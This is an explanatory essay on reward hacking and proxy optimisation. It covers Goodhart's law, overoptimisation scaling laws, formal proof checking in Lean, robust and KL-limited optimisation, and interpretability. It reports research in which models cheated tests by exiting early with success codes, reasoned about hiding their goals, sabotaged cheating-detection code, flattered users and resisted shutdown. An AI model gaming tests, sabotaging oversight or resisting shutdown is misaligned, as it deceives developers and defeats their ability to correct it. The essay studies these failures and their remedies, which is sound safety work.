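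All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and training has changed since. But Dharna and colleagues, whose 2026 collection includes 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, argue that newer and more general models have not solved the problem and can make it worse. Their evidence is a set of individual cases, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is.

### How cheating on tests spread to other misconduct

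*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by researchers at Anthropic in November 2025, found that a model that learned to cheat on tests also began to behave badly in situations that had nothing to do with tests. This is more worrying than a few programs that pass their tests by a trick, which a developer might accept because automatic tests are a convenient training signal.

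The researchers started with a model that had only been pre-trained and told it about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. One trick was to end the test program early with the code that signals success, before any test could fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks worked on them. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

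At about the point in training when the model's cheating rose sharply, it also did worse on separate tests for other misconduct, which the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses involved reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding something else. When they gave it the code of a project for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

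A likely explanation is that pre-training had taught the model to associate cheating with other kinds of dishonesty, because the two often appear together in human writing. When training then rewarded acts that the model had learned to class as cheating, it also strengthened the other dishonest behaviour.

The usual remedy worked only in part. Further training on human feedback, using ordinary chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but left the misconduct in place when it worked as an agent. Three other changes helped:

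- preventing the cheating, for example by closing the loopholes or penalising the tricks;
- giving the safety training a wider variety of situations, including agent work;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, a method called *inoculation prompting*.

Inoculation prompting reduced the misconduct by 75–90%, although the model kept cheating on tests in more than 99% of cases. This fits the explanation above. If the instructions permit a trick, using it no longer counts as dishonest, so training on it doesn't make the model more dishonest in general. The method therefore limits how far the misconduct spreads but doesn't fix the proxy.

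The set-up deliberately made cheating likely by using vulnerable tasks and giving the models advance knowledge of the tricks. It shows that the spread can happen under realistic training, but not how often it does. The later paper *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the main finding. Misalignment clearly rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well as those that had never cheated.

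*Shallow Beliefs* also describes an alternative to the special instructions, in which the researchers trained a model on invented documents until it held that cheating on tests was compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this view under hostile questioning and in debate, and approved of its own cheating when shown examples. But unlike the instructions, this belief did not protect it from the wider misconduct, so a belief that a model states and defends may have little influence on how it generalises from training.

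A second difficulty is that a remedy may only appear to work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misconduct, so that it appears only when the context contains particular triggers. Anthropic's model, which behaved well in chats but was still harmful as an agent, is an example.

### The best case: machine-checked proof

Mathematics comes closest to having a verifier that nobody can fool. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows, by fixed rules, from earlier results and a short list of axioms. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, how long it is or how persuasive it sounds. A developer can reward a model whenever the kernel accepts a proof, and search for proofs as hard as computing power allows.

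Even here the developer has to set up the check carefully. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and accepts the file with a warning. Authors can also add their own axioms. A training program that rewarded any file Lean accepts without an error would therefore give full marks to a one-word proof. This is easy to prevent because Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on, and "sorry" appears in that list.

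In 2026, AI systems used this kind of checking on some of the best-known theorems in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model turned the proof into a formal one in 30 hours.

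The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was still open when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. No human referee could have read that much in a year. When the only question is whether the hypothesis is true, passing the automatic check, which is the proxy, coincides with the real goal.

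#### Is a proof what mathematicians want?

Two months earlier, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics when they use famous problems as benchmarks.

The argument has the same form as the one about extra heartbeats and deaths. For centuries, mathematicians could rarely prove a hard theorem without understanding much of why it was true, and the new ideas in the proof were often worth more than the theorem. A proof was therefore a reliable sign of understanding. A system trained to produce proofs that the kernel accepts can do so without that understanding, because the kernel accepts a valid proof whether or not it contains an idea that anyone can use.

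Reading the 17-million-line proof at ten seconds a line would take more than 23 years of full-time work. A 76,000-line version, which appeared on 25 November, would take about five weeks. Such a proof can therefore be shortened a great deal after the fact, and a shorter proof gives people a better chance of finding the ideas in it. But the kernel accepts both versions, so a developer who wanted training to favour the shorter one would have to add another reward. Length is only a proxy for clarity, since a very short proof can also be very obscure.

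How much this matters depends on what someone wants the theorem for. Many published results begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the mathematicians who proved them lose nothing, because they can now drop the condition without understanding the proof. A mathematician who hoped the proof would explain the primes may have gained much less. The medallists' claim of harm also concerns what happens to a field when companies compete over its hardest problems, which no proof checker can settle.

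#### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to read the statement to judge whether it means what its author intended. Someone who writes down Fermat's Last Theorem and forgets the word "positive" has written a false statement, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. This mistake is easy to catch because no proof will go through. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because the kernel accepts the proof and the mistake can go unnoticed.

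A programmer who wants to prove in Lean that a shop's software never sells more than it has in stock might write the condition as "stock − sales is at least 0". If both quantities are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the condition holds whatever the software does. A model can prove it in one line, and Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, will correctly accept the proof even if the software lets the shop sell five items when it has only three.

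For a famous theorem, the risk of proving the wrong statement is small. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines plus the definitions behind them, and many experts know exactly what it should say, so checking the statement is far less work than checking the proof. Software usually lacks such a short, agreed statement. For example, a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list also meets that condition, so the programmer must add that the output contains the same items as the input. A program that handles bank transfers or patient records needs far more conditions, and someone has to think of each one before a proof can cover it.

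## How far can a proxy be pushed before the real goal suffers?

A developer can search for proofs that Lean's kernel accepts for as long as computing power allows, because a valid proof stays valid however long the search took. Few proxies can be pushed this far. Clicks, approval ratings and test results usually follow the real goal for a while, but further training then keeps raising the proxy while the real goal stalls or gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

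### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it:

- *Regressional*: a high proxy score is partly luck or error, so choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest errors.
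- *Extremal*: a relation that holds at ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones.
- *Causal*: the proxy predicts the goal without causing it, so raising the proxy does not raise the goal, as with extra heartbeats and deaths.
- *Adversarial*: someone who knows the proxy has a reason to raise it without serving the goal.

The regressional mechanism is the mildest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work it out for a proxy score equal to an answer's true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, an answer with proxy score s has an expected true quality of

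s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 is really worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The proxy exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better answer, so this kind of noise can never make the real goal fall.

A proxy's error does more damage if it is usually small but occasionally enormous. Maier and colleagues summarise recent theorems that compare how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the goal, optimising the proxy stays useful. As they become more common in the error, the link between proxy and goal first weakens to zero and then turns negative, so that raising the proxy lowers the goal. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions.

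### Limited resources

A proxy can also do harm without any noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and the proxy depends on only some of the attributes.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a system pushes a proxy that omits some attributes of the real goal as far as it will go and settles in one state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one of them were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy includes.

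Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose the feed starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and no attribute can go below zero. If the system moves resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, the highest possible, when every attribute is at 5. The proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, but by then the total has fallen to 14.1.

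#### When does the system end up worse than it started?

The philosopher Sven Neth uses a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). The world has x units of happiness and y units of beauty, and its value is x + y. Neither x nor y can be negative, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising x gives y = 0 and 2^x = 19, so x and the total value are both about 4.25.

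Neth doesn't specify the route, but suppose the system starts at x = 3 and y = 3, first uses up the spare resources and then takes them from beauty:

| Happiness x (the proxy) | Beauty y | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Most of the loss comes at the end. Raising the proxy from 4 to 4.25 costs two whole units of beauty.

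If the world instead starts at x = 2 and y = 2, the total is 4 at the beginning and 4.25 at the end. Maximising the proxy leaves people slightly better off, although stopping at x = 4 and y = 2 would have given them 6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a general condition for when optimising an incomplete proxy causes harm. It concerns the set of states that respect the resource limit and reach a given level of value, ignoring the minimum set for each attribute. For every level of value, this set must be compact, meaning that it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. They proved that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, value can fall below any level if the minimum for some omitted attribute is low enough.

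Neth objects to the theorem's proviso that the minimum be low enough, which may not hold. His example satisfies compactness, yet the world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because beauty cannot fall below zero.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose the value is 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))) instead of x + y. This value stays between 0 and 1, so compactness fails. But it ranks all states in the same order as x + y, so maximising the proxy still takes the world from (3, 3) to a worse state.

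He proposes two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest possible value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: at the start, some omitted attribute is above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

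In the example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point, because the best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

For the employer in the hiring example, Actual Balance is a reasonable assumption. If the firm already hires fairly lawfully, no gain in productivity is likely to make up for hiring with no regard for the law. But these results only describe where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins. Measuring everything that matters is also worthwhile if the burden of doing so is smaller than the loss from using the proxy. In the example, that loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4 units.

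### Is any proxy safe to push without limit?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot should prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such conflict arises, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

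The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, and another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0.5 and 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

A proxy and a true reward are unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), this is true only in two uninteresting cases. Either one of the rewards gives every policy the same value, or both rank all policies identically. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy. Over any finite set of policies, however, there is always at least one unhackable pair outside these two cases.

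A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Policies that act at random can be adjusted slightly in any direction, so if two rewards rank policies differently, some of those adjustments must be improvements under one reward but not the other.

A hackable proxy can still be useful, because the theorem proves only that a harmful change exists, not that training will make it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. They cite a study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

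Other researchers use a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. It compares a reference policy, such as one a developer already trusts, with the policy that maximises a proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if maximising it gives a lower true reward than following the reference policy. By this standard, hacking occurs in Neth's world if it starts at (3, 3) but not if it starts at (2, 2).

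### Measuring the turning point

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how performance on the real goal changes as a language model trains against a reward model. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used another reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by picking the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, learned from these labels and served as proxies. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

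They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far the result had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that developers also use as a penalty in training. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
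- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the method and on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives this curve:

| Distance d | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold score R | 0 | 1.88 | 2.5 | 1.88 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting value at d = 10. Under this formula, the gain is always gone at twice the distance of the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

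With these invented values, best-of-n sampling would rarely do any harm. The divergence for n answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows so slowly that reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to every question. The 60,000 answers in the largest experiment correspond to a distance of about 3.2. Weaker proxies have earlier peaks, though, so fewer answers could be enough to do harm.

The best-of-n formula also passed a demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Among their other findings:

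- Larger reward models lost less to overoptimisation, and the change with size was smooth enough to predict the peak score.
- More labels helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.
- A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same effect, so the same distance can mean different amounts of optimisation. A developer cannot take a distance that is safe for one method and assume it is safe for another.

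These results date from 2022 and come from models of the GPT-3 family. The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the curves show the loss from imitating it imperfectly but exclude any loss from errors in how the gold model represents human preferences.

#### Later tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether the pattern holds without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on people's choices between answers in a single step. The study used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore still occurred without a reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't help and may have made it worse.

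Debate training at Google DeepMind showed the same pattern when the judge had no critic to help it. The formulas are less certain than the shape of the curve. Nobody derived them from a theory, and Gao and colleagues note that their formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong near the start, where its slope is infinite.

### Staying close to a trusted model

If a proxy is reliable near the behaviour a developer already trusts, the developer can limit how far training moves from that behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that such a limit can make even a very crude proxy useful. They start from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. A system then chooses new probabilities for these policies to maximise the average proxy reward minus the usual KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient is 1/λ, where λ is the optimisation pressure.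 Suppose there is some chance that the starting policies are not all equally good in reality. Then, for any limit on the information in the proxy, however small, some proxy within that limit does better on average than the starting policies at some positive λ (Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' law).

A small push towards a proxy helps whenever the proxy and the real reward go together among the things the system already does. A larger push favours whatever scores highest, including rare behaviour where they part ways. Suppose a trusted model gives three kinds of answer:

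- an ordinary answer (50% of the time), worth 0 to the user and scored 0 by the proxy;
- a useful answer (49.9%), worth 1 and scored 1;
- a trick (0.1%), worth −20 and scored 3.

The probabilities change as in the flattery example, with a multiplier of e^(λ × score):

| Pressure λ | Share of tricks | Average proxy score | Average real value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
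| 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 43.5% | 1.84 | −8.16 |

The proxy score rises in every row, so a developer who watches only the proxy gets no warning. The safe amount of pressure also depends on the starting model. If that model used the trick only once in a million answers, the average real value at λ = 2 would be 0.88.

Theorem 3 proves that the right λ and the right proxy exist, but it doesn't help a developer find them. The penalty also looks less useful in the experiments of Gao and colleagues than in the theorem. When they added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the gold score at any given distance stayed the same. The penalty only made the model stop moving sooner, much like ending training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the details of their set-up.

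#### Knowing when to stop

Neth suggests a strategy he calls chill optimisation, which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop if things get worse, then look for a better proxy and start again. This requires only a sense of whether the real goal is improving, not a way to calculate how well it is being met. It does not guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, because the real goal may start to suffer as soon as the proxy is optimised.

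Even finding out whether the real goal has suffered can be expensive. If experts accept half of a model's answers, they would have to review about 5,000 answers at each of two checkpoints for a fall of 2 percentage points to be twice its standard error. At the $86 per review that OpenAI estimated for GDPval, each checkpoint would cost $430,000. Developers with smaller budgets will notice only larger falls. Developers also have to be able to stop the system, and Neth points to some evidence that language models resist being switched off, although it is unclear how much of this is role play.

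In theory, changing the proxy during optimisation can do better than keeping it fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a designer who repeatedly identifies the attributes that are currently worth most and least for the resources they use. If the proxy always covers these two and the system leaves the others alone, the world converges on the best possible state, assuming compactness. In the feed example, the designer would add community well-being to the proxy as soon as it became scarce. Neth replies that a designer who could measure every attribute, and how much each one matters, would hardly need a proxy.

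### Preparing for more than one possible goal

A developer who doesn't know the real reward can train for a range of possible rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the real reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that a trusted policy visits. Many rewards fit this assumption, and the method looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

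The policy's improvement over the trusted one is then at least

r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²)

The result is in standard deviations of the real reward under the trusted policy. E is the new policy's average proxy reward minus the trusted policy's, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the trusted one's, and is zero if they are the same. The formula takes the part of the proxy that correlates with the real reward and subtracts the largest loss that the unknown part could cause.

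Suppose a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation and χ² is 2. If the correlation between the proxy and the real reward is 0.9, the real reward improves by at least 0.46 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.7, the guaranteed minimum change is −0.01, and at 0.4 it is −0.52. The real reward may still have improved in the last two cases, but the bound does not guarantee it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering game and training a chatbot. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, which penalises distance from the trusted policy without considering other rewards. This comparison favours the new method, which optimises worst-case results. In a fairer test, using features of the real reward that had been missing from training, the new method lost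 little performance. It also stayed competitive on the real reward.

The correlation r is hard to know in practice. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The guarantee no longer holds if the new policy enters situations that the trusted policy never visits, which the correlation does not cover. A capable system is likely to find its most surprising ways to exploit the proxy there.

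A simpler precaution is to give less weight to uncertain rewards. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces a reward when several value estimates disagree or when human ratings vary. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small simulated worlds with artificial raters. The method relies on the proxy being wrong mainly where the estimates or raters disagree. If most raters like flattery, they will agree on a high score for a flattering answer, and the method will not reduce it much.

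### Many requirements, with some held back

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training a model on many requirements, each with its own threshold. They call this Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard framework in learning theory. They work out how much testing it takes to find out whether the model also meets requirements it never trained on.

For each requirement, the test takes the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the threshold and squares it, counting zero if the model meets the requirement. The *misalignment gap* is the average of these squares over the whole collection of requirements, minus the average over those used in training. Theorem 1 gives the amount of testing that estimates the gap to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further out:

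- number of requirements to draw: N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε², rounded up
- new examples for each: k = 1/ε, rounded up

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 8 × 4.382 / 0.01, which rounds up to 3,506, and k is 10. The developer draws 3,506 requirements from the whole collection and tests the model on 10 examples of each, then does the same with 3,506 draws from the training requirements, where repeats are allowed, and subtracts one average from the other. This takes 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

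An error of 0.1 is larger than it sounds, because the test squares each shortfall. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and a model that misses every unseen requirement by 0.3 has an average squared shortfall of only 0.09, so the test could fail to tell it from a model that meets them all. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 requirements and 70 million examples. Another estimator in the same paper needs far fewer examples, but the number of requirements still grows with 1/ε², and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can avoid this in general.

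They also describe a yes-or-no check that needs fewer examples. Suppose a developer wants to rule out models that miss more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1. The developer draws 60 requirements, tests 35 examples of each (2,100 in total) and accepts the model only if it passes all 60. A model that bad passes at most 5% of the time. However, a model that only just meets its requirements will probably fail one of them by chance, so a model needs some margin to pass reliably.

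These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The model does not change once testing has begun. A developer who uses the results to improve it needs new requirements for the next test.
- All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1.
- The test requirements are independent random draws from the collection, and so are the examples for each.
- The collection represents what people want.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If nobody at the firm thought about applicants who might take maternity leave, none of the 3,506 requirements will cover them, and the gap can be zero even if the model discriminates against them. Writing thousands of different requirements by hand is also impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose them, but note that it might share the blind spots of the model under test. The theorem also does not establish how many requirements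 a model must train on before it will meet new ones.

### Does optimisation need a limit?

Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. No objective captures exactly what developers intend, and its errors can grow in any direction it leaves unconstrained. They therefore consider it plausible that raising the proxy will eventually harm the real goal. Nobody can calculate the turning point beforehand, because that would require a formula for the real goal. A capable system might also resist correction, so developers who wait to see the harm may be too late to stop it. Maier and colleagues propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting model size.

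Marklund and colleagues accept that most known examples of reward hacking are mild and that developers can fix them. OpenAI, for example, replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But Marklund and colleagues doubt that patching will be enough for much more capable systems, such as the agent in their power-grid example.

Patching has worked less well outside AI laboratories. It worked for GPT-4o because users could see the flattery and OpenAI could restore the old model. With the heart drugs and the hospital software, the fault stayed hidden until someone measured the real goal separately, and by then the drugs had killed patients.

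The weakest step in the argument for a limit is the claim that errors will eventually dominate. It rests on theorems about particular distributions, and nobody has measured how often extreme errors occur in a real system's objective. Gao and colleagues also showed that an overoptimisation curve can be predictable when something stands in for the real goal. If the turning point is unknown, a limit may as easily be too high as too low. Choosing a sensible limit still requires measuring the real goal, and a limit that is too low gives up benefits. In Neth's world, a system that starts at (2, 2) and is not allowed to move stays at 4 when it could have reached 6.

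The two sides would disagree less if they measured harm on the same scale. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points. One is the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. The other is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, as if the benefits of past human effort had disappeared. If these are worth 100 and 0, a robot that breaks a vase might leave a value of 99.99, while a system that leaves 20 has undone 80% of the benefits. Every proxy failure described so far, including those that killed people, would score very close to 100.

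That record comes from systems with limited powers, so it is weak evidence about stronger ones. Monitoring and patching seem enough where failures show up quickly and people can undo them, as with a chatbot's tone. The case for a limit is much stronger for a system that runs a power grid, where a single failure could be irreversible, even though nobody can calculate exactly where the limit should be.

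## Can we inspect why a trained model does what it does?

Researchers found the faults in the heart drugs and the hospital software because they could measure the real goal separately. A developer who can't measure it can still look at how a model reaches its decisions and ask whether the reasons are acceptable.

Accuracy and similar scores need only a model's predictions and the correct answers, so a developer can calculate them for any model. Lipton argues that someone who has those scores and still asks for an interpretation must want something the scores leave out. Some people may only want reassurance, but Lipton finds a common theme in the research, a mismatch between what training measures and the consequences of mistakes when the model is used.

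Doshi-Velez and Kim add that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check it against criteria that nobody managed to put into the objective. This works because recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing every bad reason in advance. The employer who cannot define ethical hiring would still object if they learned that the model marks applicants down for a nine-month gap in their work history.

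### The pneumonia model

In a well-known case, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, and one rule lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma.

Caruana (2017) explains in lecture slides that the pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other patients. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that kept their death rate low.

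Testing the model on more of the hospitals' records could not have revealed the problem, because every asthmatic in them was treated. Suppose 10% of other patients die, 5% of asthmatics die with intensive treatment, and 20% of asthmatics would die without it. The best-scoring prediction for the asthmatics in the records is then 5%. With the spam filter's logarithmic loss, where lower is better, a model that gives them a 5% risk has an average loss of 0.199 on them, compared with 0.215 for a model that gives them 10% and 0.292 for one that gives them 20%. The 20% model looks the worst, although 20% is the right figure for deciding whom to send home. Collecting the missing records would mean withholding treatment from asthmatics, which Caruana notes would be unethical.

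The researchers also had a neural network, which had probably learned the same asthma pattern, but nobody could see this in its weights. Caruana points out that even if they had removed that pattern, the network might have contained other bad patterns that the rules had missed.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using generalised additive models, a type that is both readable and accurate. Such a model has a separate curve for each input. It takes one number from each curve, adds the numbers and converts the total into a probability. With the figures above, an ordinary patient might have a total of −2.20, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Asthma contributes −0.75, so an asthmatic's total is −2.95, which corresponds to 5%. A doctor who looks through the curves can spot the negative number for asthma and delete it without changing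 the rest. The asthmatic's risk then becomes 10%, which is only half the true risk without treatment, so someone with medical knowledge has to supply a better number.

Caruana's 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, also list chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway among the conditions that appeared to lower the risk of death. Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. The original model is correct for a health insurer predicting how many patients will die under the usual care, but a hospital must repair it before using it to choose treatments.

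*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) reports that readable additive models trained on pneumonia records from 1989 were about as accurate as neural networks. The additive models' curves also showed sudden jumps in the risk of death at certain levels of urea in the blood. Illness should worsen gradually as urea rises, so the jumps suggest that doctors change the treatment at those levels.

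Additive models suit hospital records, which have a modest number of meaningful inputs. Lipton points out that even a rule list or a linear model can grow too large for anyone to follow. For larger systems, researchers produce explanations after training, read what a language model writes as it works, or examine the network's internal parts.

### Explanations produced after training

The main approach, called feature attribution, divides a prediction among the inputs. One method calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory. It starts with a typical case, changes the inputs one at a time to match the case in question, and records how far the prediction moves with each change. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the changes for each input.

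The numbers are easy to misread. Suppose a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half their age, and a disease that is equally common at all ages raises it. A good model would use

score = blood pressure − 100 − (age / 2)

A healthy 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 125 and a healthy 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 135 both score 0. If the 50-year-old is the typical case, the method splits the 70-year-old's score into +10 for blood pressure and −10 for age. The model uses age only to correct the blood pressure reading, but a doctor could conclude that it treats old age as protection against the disease, which looks like the asthma mistake, and reject a model that works perfectly.

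*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows that many popular methods give importance to inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome, like age in this example. Readable models have the same problem. The formula above is one, and its minus sign is just as misleading. People need to know how the data arose to interpret either the results of these methods or a readable model. The doctors could recognise the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics.

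*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations can produce real knowledge if researchers acknowledge their limits and test what they suggest. For example, an attribution that highlights an unsuspected gene gives biologists an experiment to run. Oh accepts that these explanations only approximate a model, and that widely used methods can do no better than guessing when used to infer a neural network's behaviour. But science often makes progress with simplified accounts.

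This is a good defence of explanations as a source of hypotheses, which is how Oh intends it. It covers models that predict natural phenomena and excludes generative ones such as chatbots. It is weaker for someone who wants to know why a model refused them a job, because that person needs the actual reason. Lipton raised this problem with European rules that give people a right to an explanation, and asked how anyone could prove that an explanation is correct and not merely soothing.

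### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. This can work very well. The system that found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work wrote in its reasoning that it was going to hack. But training often rewards only the final answer, so the written steps need not match the computation that produced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical review of the field, cites several studies in which the written steps often did not match the computation.

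Researchers can plant a cue to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. For example, they might write a prompt whose worked examples all have the answer A, then check whether this makes the model switch to A on a new question. If it does, and the written reasoning gives only other grounds for A, the reasoning has omitted the cause of the switch.

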